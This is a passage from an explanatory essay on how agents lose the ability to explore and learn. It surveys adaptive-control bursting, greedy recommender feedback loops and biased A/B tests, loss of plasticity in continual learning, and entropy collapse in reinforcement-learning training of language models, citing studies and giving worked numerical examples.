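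*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists bursting among the problems that justified some engineers' distrust of adaptive control. But controllers can often do their job without persistent excitation. Tsakalis notes that modified algorithms keep the average error low, and that the difficulty is the peaks in the error. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle moving at nearly constant velocity. The parameter estimates never converge, but the system stays within its safety limits.

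A controller with an outdated model may therefore lose nothing for years and then a great deal at once, when someone gives it a different task. In the bandit problem, an agent that has stopped trying option B loses a little at every step and never detects the loss.

### What the remedies give up

A dead zone stops the estimator from updating while the error is below a threshold, so that noise can't shift the estimates. This reduces accuracy, because the controller tolerates any error under the threshold. A dead zone also requires an upper limit on the disturbance, which España and Praly warn may not be known. In Tsakalis's simulation, the system alternated between 85 time units with a weak target signal and a disturbance, and 15 units with a target of 1 and no disturbance. The standard controller's estimates drifted so far in the weak phase that the system was unstable when the target rose.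 A dead zone made the resulting bursts much smaller, but the peak error was still close to 2. A dead zone offers no protection if the plant itself drifts, since an error of zero is always under the threshold.

Another remedy, called leakage, constantly pulls the estimates towards chosen default values. Hovd and Bitmead object that this biases the estimates, which usually makes steady performance worse. España and Praly cite a case in which leakage caused bursts in a system that had none before. Hovd and Bitmead propose applying the pull only in directions where the data provide no information. This stopped the drift in their simulations without biasing the rest of the model. But like the neutral baseline of Störck and colleagues, this method replaces an old guess with a default one and provides no new information about the plant.

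Engineers can also put bounds on the parameters. The worst burst is proportional to the width of the allowed range, but the engineer has to know that range in advance. Tsakalis tested a method that narrows the range during operation by ruling out values inconsistent with past measurements. This limited the bursts and let the error fall to zero when there was no disturbance. The method works only if the plant is constant, because a change in the plant may make a value correct after it has been ruled out.

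Forgetting old data helped in changing bandit problems, where it prompted new trials, but a controller that forgets without probing just discards the only data it had. Hovd and Bitmead explain that a standard least-squares estimator that forgets nothing eventually stops updating and can't follow even slow changes. One that forgets can follow them, but its estimates may drift when the input is too uniform.

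### Deliberate probing

The remaining remedy is to add a small varying signal to the controller's input. The hospital robot, for example, might speed up and slow down slightly in an empty corridor. According to Tsakalis, the signal has to be strong enough to stand out from the disturbances but weak enough to interfere little with the task. He suggests that the worst error could then be about as large as the worst disturbance, instead of as large as the whole parameter range.

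It is tempting to reduce the probing once predictions are good. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, explain why this is unsafe: small prediction errors don't show that the parameters are right. Earlier schemes that tied probing to error therefore kept a small minimum amount, so that probing could pick up again after a change. Oveissi and Goel tie it to the estimator's uncertainty instead:

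σ = σ₀ · (p / p₀)^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here σ is the strength of the probing signal, p is the estimator's uncertainty in the direction it knows least about, and σ₀ and p₀ are their starting values. Because β is less than 1, the probing fades more slowly than the uncertainty. The paper proves that both go to zero and that the estimates converge to the true values. In a simulation with six unknown parameters, the normal input was two sine waves, which are enough to identify only four. The estimates became correct with either constant or fading probing, but never without probing.

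This is close to what Byrnes has in mind for curiosity, and the proof shows that it can work for a constant plant. But the estimator never forgets, so p can never rise, and the probing would not restart if the plant changed. Oveissi and Goel leave forgetting to future work. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a similar pattern as the optimal policy for a plant with constant parameters. The controller adds randomness while it has too little data and becomes deterministic once it has enough.

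Engineers use "dual control" to mean choosing inputs that both steer the plant and reveal how it works. This is their version of the value-of-information calculation. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that dynamic programming gives the best dual controller in principle, but that the computation is generally intractable. An agent that relied on instrumental exploration would usually have to approximate the value-of-information calculation too.

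### Controllers that learn with neural networks

Controllers that use neural networks have this problem too. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) shows that an aircraft's tracking error can stay small while the network's weights drift indefinitely. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) describes how successful control can itself reduce the variation needed to tell one set of controller parameters from another.

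Some recent methods build probing into the learning. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) starts from the fact that a controller with a fixed linear rule can't identify its plant, because several plants would produce the same data. Existing policy-gradient methods add a random perturbation to every input. The new method instead changes the objective so that the best policy is itself random, and the same objective accounts for the control performance lost to probing. The exploration still comes from a term the designer added, much like an entropy bonus.

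Other adaptive controllers do not use probing. *Physics-based Online Adaptive Koopman Model Predictive Attitude Control for Combined Spacecraft* (2026) describes one that relies on manoeuvres and disturbances to supply variation. When the spacecraft is steady, the controller's learned model moves back towards its initial model.

Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, make the strongest case for a controller that mostly doesn't explore. Their controller is designed to cancel everything predictable in the plant's output, leaving only random disturbance whose average power is known. If the plant changes and the old control rule no longer fits, the output power rises and sets off an alarm. The controller explores only at the start and after each alarm. For a fixed number of changes, its regret grows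 only with the logarithm of the running time. In bandit problems where unplayed options can change unseen, the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as the square root of the running time, even with only two changes.

The method depends on knowing how well a perfect controller would do. The hospital robot has no such benchmark for its routes, so it would still miss the lift repair. Madhusudanarao and Singh also exclude very weak changes and those that don't alter the output power. A change that leaves the best control rule the same does no harm in the current task, but it could matter in the next one, as the worn tyres did when the load increased.

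*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with changes that the current policy hides. Before the next task is known, the method locates the change and then probes within a small, fixed budget. Once it has the task, it decides whether to deploy the controller or abstain.

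## A video platform that recommends only what it knows

Most of the evidence on bandits and adaptive controllers comes from proofs and simulations, but commercial recommender systems allow live experiments on very large numbers of people. A recommender's actions are the items it shows, and its reward is a measure of engagement or satisfaction, such as whether people watch a video to the end. Engineers usually make a recommender explore directly, for example by having it show a new video to a few people, rather than through a curiosity reward. The experiments therefore show what happens when exploratory behaviour stops while the weights keep updating.

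### The closed feedback loop

A recommender learns mostly from viewers' reactions to the videos it shows. A greedy ranker always shows the video it estimates the viewer is most likely to enjoy. If it estimates a 50% chance for an established video and 30% for a new upload, it never shows the upload, so it gets no data to correct its estimate, even if 70% of viewers would enjoy the upload. Retraining every hour doesn't help, because the new data includes no reactions to the upload.

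The hospital robot missed the lift repair for the same reason. But a video platform gets new videos every day, so a greedy recommender's knowledge goes out of date even if nobody's tastes change.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop at Pinterest, a site where people find and save images and products. An item's past engagement predicts its future engagement so well that ranking models came to rely on it too heavily, rating new items too low and old ones too high. New items then appeared less often, which left even less data about them for the next round of training. Giving more weight to the few existing examples of new items was not enough to correct this.

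Because a platform's users differ, even a greedy ranker may show some new videos, but not those it scores low for every viewer.

### Why ordinary tests favour the greedy ranker

Companies usually compare two rankers with an A/B test, in which each ranker serves a random share of the users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why this doesn't work for exploration. Both groups draw on the same stock of videos, so when one ranker discovers a good new video, the other can recommend it too, but only the exploring ranker's users are shown the new videos that turn out to be bad.

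Suppose known videos satisfy viewers 50% of the time. An exploring ranker gives 5% of its slots to unknown videos, which satisfy viewers only 20% of the time, but its discoveries raise the figure for the other slots to 55%. If half the platform's users are enough to make the same discoveries, the results are:

| | Greedy ranker | Exploring ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction when each ranker runs the whole platform | 50% | 53.25% |
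| Satisfaction in an A/B test with shared videos and data | 55% | 53.25% |

The test shows the greedy ranker ahead by 1.75 points, although a platform that switched to it would lose 3.25.

In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove that a test comparing two bandit algorithms can pick the worse one when they share data. A greedy algorithm running alone has linear regret, but when it shares data with a standard exploring algorithm, its regret stays below a constant however long the test runs. The test therefore picks the greedy algorithm, by a margin that grows only with the logarithm of the running time, while the true loss from choosing it grows in proportion to the running time. The test still picks the right winner if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much.

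There is field evidence that rankers share discoveries in this way. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which a large recommender system promoted recent content in some countries and not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with the promoted content was higher in those whose earlier viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had it.

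A developer could therefore switch exploration off, get a test result that favours the change, and still make recommendations worse. Companies tend to move users to a new algorithm in stages, so Li and colleagues suggest tracking overall performance as they do. If it falls as more users move to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. In the example, average satisfaction would fall from about 54% with half the users on each ranker to 50% with everyone on the greedy one. On a real platform the fall might come late, because past discoveries stay useful for a while.

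### Separate stocks of videos

Training each ranker only on its own users' data can stop the sharing. But Brennan and colleagues warn that rankers get worse with less data, and that the smaller group's ranker may decline more, which would distort the comparison again.

Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%. Discoveries in one group then can't help the other. Keeping the two percentages equal leaves the number of viewers per video about the same as on the full platform.

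They used this design at Google, on a short-form video platform with billions of users, to compare recommendation with and without exploration. Over three months, exploration raised the number of videos passing the higher of several popularity thresholds by about 50%. The gap widened over time, partly because video creators responded to the exploration. That part of the gain would not occur in an environment that doesn't react to exploration, such as a hospital's corridors.

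In a second experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether the size of the stock matters to viewers. For four weeks, they removed a random part of it for some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over the weeks, so a test lasting a few days would have missed most of it.

They also tested a ranker that explores by sampling from its own uncertainty, which is Thompson sampling adapted to a neural network. The network turns each pairing of a user and a video into a list of features, φ, and predicts a score from them. The ranker then adds a random amount to the score:

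sampled score = predicted score + α · √(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ) · z

H = λI + the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over past examples

Here z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, α sets the amount of exploration, and λ is a small positive constant. Like the integral in the test for persistent excitation, the sum in H is small in directions where the data have varied little, so the ranker adds the most randomness to the scores of unfamiliar kinds of video. If a familiar video has a predicted score of 6 with almost no uncertainty, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted score of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the unfamiliar video ranks first about one time in six, whereas a greedy ranker would never show it.

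In a six-week live test, this ranker raised measures of fresh content by 1.2% to 2.6% and the number of topics by 1.25%. User satisfaction also rose.

### Does the larger stock explain the satisfaction?

The case for a long-term benefit rests on two findings: exploration increases the number of videos that find an audience, and users are less satisfied when there are fewer videos. But Su and colleagues removed videos at random rather than removing the ones that exploration adds. Random removal may exaggerate the harm of not exploring, because it takes away some established favourites that a greedy ranker would have kept. It could also understate the harm, because it takes away many videos that hardly anyone watches and leaves many new ones in place.

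A further test by Su and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the two groups' data apart. A purely greedy ranker trained on exploration data gained in user satisfaction over three months. This is more direct evidence that the information itself has value. It also shows that the ranker serving users need not explore, provided that something else supplies the data, much as Gwern suggested for fleets of robots.

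Gudmundsson and colleagues designed a different comparison at Pinterest. One group of users saw only content that existed before the experiment began. The other group also got new content but lost an equal amount at random, so that it didn't have more to choose from. Exploration had a negative effect at first, but better long-term retention outweighed it. In 2025, new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5%. Other sessions rose much less, by about 3.5% in North America and 2% elsewhere, judging by the ratios in their paper.

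Pinterest would probably lose less than these figures suggest if it stopped exploring, because the first group got no new content at all, while a greedy recommender would still show some new items that resembled old favourites. Better predictions can also replace some exploration. Pinterest's engineers randomly hid engagement histories from the model during training so that it learned to rely more on items' content. On one part of the site, improvements to the ranking model's inputs, including this one, raised engagement with little-explored items by 18.5%. Adding a simple bonus for uncertainty raised it by 3.1%, and a more elaborate bonus added another 5.3%. Keeping a separate stock of promising new items, to guarantee them a place among the candidates, raised it by 16.9%.

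Gudmundsson and colleagues also object to splitting the stock of content as Su and colleagues did. Pinterest would have to divide several kinds of content across three main parts of the site, which would cost too much. Users who see only a fraction of the content also behave differently from ordinary users and get worse service, which limits how many such tests a company can run at once. Companies therefore have the most difficulty running the tests that can detect the benefit of exploration.

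### What exploration costs the viewer

The downside of exploration is easier to measure. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (2018), Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues asked more than 600 people to choose a film from a made-up streaming service. A panel recommended five films at a time, and the researchers replaced between none and all five with exploratory choices, picked at random to see the worst that exploration could do.

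People reported no significant change in how relevant, helpful or transparent the recommendations were when one or two films in the panel were random. *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an account of the study from Microsoft, where part of the team worked, describes a fairly sharp threshold beyond that point. People also interacted much less with the recommendations when most were random, so heavy exploration gave the system less to learn from and made the service worse.

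The result may not fully apply to short videos. A person looking at five films can ignore two of them, but an app that plays one video at a time makes the viewer watch at least the start of each exploratory video. Finding no significant effect among 600 people also doesn't rule out a small loss that would matter to a company with a billion users.

Exploration may also please users directly. *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2021) argues from live experiments that users benefit from serendipity, meaning recommendations that are both unexpected and welcome, even before the model improves.

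### Cheaper exploration since 2025

More recent research is mostly about how to explore with less waste. At YouTube, Wang, Jiao and colleagues added a filter that withholds a new video from viewers who are unlikely to enjoy it (*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, 2025). If a video satisfies 40% of its viewers, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the filter skips anyone whose predicted chance of enjoying it is below 30%. They tested the filter by splitting users and videos together, as Su and colleagues had. The platform showed 20% fewer exploratory videos while the stock it could recommend from grew by 10%, so the amount of exploration is a poor guide to how much a system learns from it.

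Other teams use language models to suggest what to try. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier exploring algorithms, including the sampling ranker of Su and colleagues, stayed partly inside the feedback loop because they learned only from moves between interests that the platform had already recorded. A language model is trained on text about interests that the platform has never connected. In their system, one language model proposes new interests for a viewer, and a second, trained on viewers' reactions, picks the most promising. A conventional recommender then chooses the videos.

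The team had first tried to train the proposing model directly on viewers' reactions, but it soon kept suggesting reliably popular words such as "cat" and "toys". Rewarding immediate approval had removed the novelty the model was meant to supply. With two separate models, the system showed a higher share of unfamiliar interests than any other recommender on the platform, and viewers liked its choices better than those of the recommenders built only to exploit known tastes. The company put the system into regular use. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports a similar gain in novelty and quality from a model that can also interpret the videos themselves.

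*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with billions of users where a language model wrote short descriptions of each person's existing interests and of new ones worth trying. In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. The platform's ranker showed videos from the new interests 41% less often than videos from the existing ones, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. This suggests that the ranker ranked videos from new interests too low, though the ones it showed may also have been unusually safe choices. The test compared the new system with the platform's existing one, so it doesn't show what would happen without any exploration. Both groups were also shown videos from the same pool, which could hide part of the benefit.

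### A reminder to go to sleep

An experiment meant to discourage late-night viewing produced a sign of a loss that nobody had noticed. It ran on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling people to go to bed, and for about a week in 2022 the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had been sent one clip, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

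*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that late-night use rose 14.75% that week and total use rose 2.18%. After the campaign, total use stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

They argue that the recommender had been showing some users so little entertainment of this kind that it collected too few reactions to justify a change, a condition they call an "inaction zone". The clips worked as forced exploration, and the recommender learned from the response. In the following weeks, it showed the treated users more gaming, anime and sports videos, and fewer music and car videos.

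The novelty of a clip doesn't easily explain changes across so many topics that lasted after the clip was gone. But the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, against 3.9% for games, so the recommender did not simply learn that people liked celebrities. The clips may also have acted partly as advertisements, which Luo and colleagues examine. The effect is also surprisingly large, implying a 93% rise in late-night use that week for people who saw a clip because of the boost.

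If the explanation is right, the platform had been falling short of its own goal, with no error in its data to reveal the problem. The recommender's improvement did not necessarily benefit users, however, since the platform had run the campaign to get them to sleep.

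## Neural networks that keep training but stop improving

The greedy recommender kept training, but on data that left out what it most needed to learn. Training can also change an agent's network in ways that stop it improving. In loss of plasticity, the network gets worse at learning from new data, even when the data are informative. In entropy collapse, the agent's choices become so predictable that it stops producing informative data, even if its network could still learn from them.

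Loss of plasticity and entropy collapse look alike because in both cases the weights keep changing while performance stalls or falls. Entropy collapse is a loss of exploration, but loss of plasticity comes from long training and affects even networks that never choose an action.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether networks given a long series of equally difficult tasks learned the later ones as well as the earlier ones. Each task used two classes, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. A network trained on 1,200 pictures from the two classes and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those leading into its two outputs, which the researchers reset.

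*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), a preprint of the same work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions. Each test covered only the two classes the network had just trained on, so forgetting earlier classes can't explain the drop.

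Previous training can improve a network's performance at first and reduce it later. In another experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 classes of pictures, receiving five new classes at a time and continuing to train on the old ones. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use on language models. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The ant learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, the ant improved for about 3 million steps but was failing in every episode by 20 million. Researchers typically end such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would not see the collapse.

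The floor stayed the same in that run, but the ant kept changing how it walked, which changed the data it learned from. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to forgetting, because the ant lost a good way of walking, and partly to loss of plasticity, because it couldn't learn one again.

### What changes inside the network

The units in many networks pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. A unit that outputs zero for every example is called "dead", and its incoming weights stop changing because no training signal passes back through it. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to a quarter of the units died. In the ant experiments, most units became inactive.

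The weights also grow during long training. Large weights can make the network's error change much more steeply in some directions than in others. Training steps small enough for the steep directions then make little progress in the flat ones. Meanwhile, the units become more alike, so a layer with hundreds of units may carry only a few distinct signals. Those signals can be enough for the current task but give the network little to use in learning the next one.

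Methods that counteract these changes also reduce the loss of plasticity, which suggests that the changes are partly its cause. Penalizing large weights helped in many cases, and adding small random adjustments to the weights helped further. But there must be other causes too, because dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without making any of the three measures clearly worse. *SingularClip* (2026) describes a growing body of work on the mechanism, including an account in which the error curves along fewer and fewer of the directions in which the weights could move.

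### Continual backpropagation

A new network starts with small random weights, and ordinary training gradually uses up this initial variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. After each example, it does the following:

1. It adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, as ordinary backpropagation does.
2. It updates a usefulness score u for each hidden unit: u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the weights w that carry this output to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer mostly ignores it.
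3. It counts the units that are old enough to replace and adds a tiny fraction of that number to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds one, it replaces the unit with the lowest score. The replacement gets random incoming weights, a score of zero and an age of zero. Its outgoing weights are also zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does.

A new unit starts with the lowest possible score, so without the minimum age for replacement, the algorithm would immediately replace it again. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement fraction of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 updates.

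This prevented the loss of plasticity in both picture experiments. On the 5,000th pair of classes, the network reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the pictures, while a new network needed about 125. With a light penalty on large weights added, the ant on the unchanging floor kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

The score measures only how useful a unit is for current data. If the hospital robot needs some units only during the annual fire drill, continual backpropagation might replace them between drills. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address forgetting.

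### Agents that cycle through games

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, on a fixed series of Atari games that it cycled through repeatedly. It played each game for 20 million frames at a time, and its weights weren't reset between games. In most games, it did fairly well on its first visit and much worse on later ones, and in some it eventually stopped improving. An agent that forgot everything between games but kept its ability to learn would have done better, assuming it matched Rainbow's first-visit performance each time. Abbas and colleagues made that assumption and didn't run such an agent.

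On later visits to the game Alien, the error stayed large, but the weights changed less and less, and fewer units were active. Abbas and colleagues reduced the problem with units that pass on both the positive and the negative part of their input, so some signal always gets through. Some of their experiments took 50 days, so they could do only a few runs, and they caution that their results don't show that such failures always occur.

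Milder changes did less harm. When the agent cycled through different modes of a single game, Abbas and colleagues found clear loss of plasticity in only one of three games. In another, Freeway, the agent did better on later visits. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found on four benchmarks that networks stay plastic longer when one task blends gradually into the next. It argues that the usual benchmarks may exaggerate the problem under realistic conditions. Dohare and colleagues found a loss in a slowly changing problem, but their network had only five hidden units, and small networks seem to lose the most.

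A robot in a hospital that changes a little each month may therefore keep its ability to learn for much longer than these experiments suggest. Dohare and colleagues also expect this loss to matter little when a developer trains a large network once and then adapts it to a few further tasks.

### Whether exploration protects a network

Byrnes wants the agent to keep learning throughout its life, so it could lose plasticity with the curiosity reward on or off. It matters for his proposal whether the agent loses more plasticity when it stops exploring.

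Exploration doesn't seem to be enough to prevent loss of plasticity. Rainbow explores using noise built into its network, and PPO picks its actions partly at random, but agents using either algorithm lost plasticity. The image classifiers had no actions to choose, so they can't have lost plasticity because they stopped exploring. The remedies that worked put random variation into the weights, which is different from varying behaviour.

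Narrower data could still make the loss worse. If the hospital robot uses one corridor for years, its network trains on little else until the corridor closes and the robot has to learn another route. Dohare and colleagues cite an experiment by Ash and Adams in which networks trained on part of a dataset before the whole could end up much less accurate than networks trained on the whole dataset from the start. But a robot that explores also gives its network more changes to adjust to, and these networks handle abrupt changes worst. In the 100-class experiment, starting with only a few classes even helped at first. So stopping exploration could plausibly speed up the loss or slow it down.

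The ant experiments don't settle this because, as Dohare and colleagues point out, a reinforcement learning algorithm's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to generate informative data. A direct test would train one agent greedily and another with exploration, then give both networks the same new data and compare how quickly they learn from it.

Freezing a network's weights stops it from losing more of its ability to learn, because training causes that loss. The developer may still face the problem later if the agent has to start learning again. The usual solution is to train a new network on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

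### Entropy in a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step, it assigns a probability p to every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The entropy of this choice is

H = −Σ p · ln p

If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, H is 1.39. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. The quantity exp(H) can be read as the effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and 1.18 in the second. Dohare and colleagues use the same formula to count the distinct signals in a layer. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the policy entropy of a language model as the average of H over the tokens in its responses to a set of prompts.

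Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model might write eight answers to a maths problem. The algorithm gives each answer an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers are correct, they get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

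If the model gives essentially the same answer to a problem eight times, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Its network may still be able to learn, but its answers no longer differ in ways it could learn from.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families on maths and programming problems without adding anything to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last two thirds of training produced less than 7% of the accuracy gain.

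They found that accuracy on test problems, R, closely followed the formula

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. Suppose that a is 10 percentage points and b is 50. With two effective options per token (H = 0.69), accuracy is 30%. When H has fallen to 0.1, accuracy is 38.9%. If H then falls to zero, accuracy rises only to 40%, and there is no entropy left to trade. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

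The formula doesn't prove that low entropy stops the improvement. Entropy and accuracy both level off during training, and a model might stop improving because it has learned all it can from the problems. Cui and colleagues note that other teams, using different models or data, have seen entropy behave differently, so the formula may not apply in every case.

### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues show that, for an idealized version of the training algorithm, one step changes entropy by approximately

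change in H ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, A)

where η is the size of the step, A is a token's advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. Entropy then falls.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, so H is 0.50. If the likely token leads to the right answer, one large step (η = 1, with A equal to the reward minus its average) raises that token's probability to 92%, and H falls to 0.29. If the unlikely token does instead, the same step lowers the likely token's probability to 60%, and H rises to 0.67.

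A pretrained model's most probable answers are often correct, so the first case is more common, and entropy keeps falling. Cui and colleagues found the covariance highest on easy problems, where the model is most often right. It also varied greatly between tokens, averaging 5.65 for the top 0.02% and 0.003 across all tokens.

### Keeping entropy up

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, like the one that kept Liu and colleagues' agent exploring after its curiosity reward reached zero. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, small bonuses barely affected entropy, and a large one made it explode. A bonus in between kept entropy steady, but the model did no better than with other methods. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

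Restraining the few tokens with very high covariance worked better. One method, Clip-Cov, leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update. Another, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. "Clip-higher" is an earlier method that allows unlikely tokens to gain probability faster.

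| Training method | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| With clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| With Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| With KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov raised the larger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on two sets of difficult competition problems. This suggests more strongly than the formula does that the models had stopped improving too early, because the same model did better with the same training problems. But the new methods also change which tokens the model learns from, so higher entropy may not account for the whole gain.

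Entropy collapse was still a problem for developers in 2026. *STARE* (2026) reports that it is common in GRPO-style training, and that making the model sample its answers more randomly only delays it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists the diversity of the training data among the factors that determine how fast entropy falls. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that maintain entropy did better than standard ones on competition maths and on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps.

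The same thing happens to agents that search for information. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring, a drop from about 1.21 effective options per token to 1.07. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training agents to do long research tasks, describes collapsed agents that kept writing and using their tools but repeated nearly identical searches.

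An agent that has found a good method should use it, so falling entropy is not always a fault. *Long-MDR* therefore diagnoses a collapse only if entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. The developer then restores a copy of the agent saved before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and smaller steps. A strong bonus from the start could disrupt learning that was going well. This schedule is roughly the reverse of Byrnes's, in which the push to explore comes early and ends once the agent is competent.

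### Raising scores by lowering entropy

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more certain of their answers without telling them which answers were right. One method, reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%. GRPO, which used the correct answers, reached 42.1%.

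This works when a model's most likely answer is usually correct. If it gives the correct answer to a problem 60% of the time, making it always give its most likely answer raises that to 100%. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the same change lowers its score to zero. Agarwal and colleagues' method accordingly did little for a Llama model that was weaker at maths. It raised the model's score on one standard benchmark from 40.6% to 41.0%, while training with correct answers raised it to 52.0%. The method also barely helped with predicting individual people's values.

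*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from training on one unlabelled example for about ten steps. The model had been trained from scratch on data checked for overlap with the tests, so the gains probably don't come from memorized test questions.

These results fit Cui and colleagues' formula, in which accuracy rises as entropy falls. Lower entropy helps a model make better use of what it has already learned. The disagreement is over whether developers should want more than that from training. Agarwal and colleagues stopped each reinforcement learning run when it did best on a separate set of problems, so their results are little evidence of how a model with almost no entropy would perform if trained for longer.

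### What carries over to deployment

Low entropy can help a frozen model that gets one attempt at each task. Agarwal and colleagues also reduced entropy while a 32-billion-parameter model was answering, without changing its weights. This raised its score on the main problems of a scientific programming test from 4.6% to 10.7%. Low entropy helps less if the model can make several attempts and check them, because nearly identical attempts will mostly fail together.

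An agent with low entropy may also still be exploring. The agent that retried option B every n steps explored, even though it followed a fixed rule and so had zero policy entropy. A language model could similarly learn to always run a test when it is unsure. However, there is some evidence that exploration and high entropy occur together in practice. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that models tend to check their work and correct mistakes when entropy is high. A search agent deployed after a collapse like the one in *Long-MDR* would presumably keep repeating its searches.

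Low entropy probably matters more if the model has to learn again, as in products that train on live user feedback. If the model always tries the same thing, its developer has little new behavior to reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that maintaining entropy improved learning when a model was trained on one task and then another.

The collapse is also relevant to Byrnes's assumption that a mature agent will keep exploring because it has learned that exploring is useful. In maths training, an agent might stop exploring because the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. An unusual solution can reveal something that improves later training, but it earns no extra reward for doing so. The greedy bandit player neglected option B for much the same reason.

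That explanation doesn't cover the research agents, whose searches can help them within the same task. By Byrnes's reasoning, they should have learned to keep looking for useful information. In *Long-MDR*, their behaviour narrowed while their reward was still below what they could eventually achieve. This shows that rewarding an agent for tasks that require exploration is not always enough to keep it exploring. It doesn't refute Byrnes's reasoning, because the agents Byrnes has in mind would plan and learn quite differently.

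## Adult songbirds without the source of variation in their song

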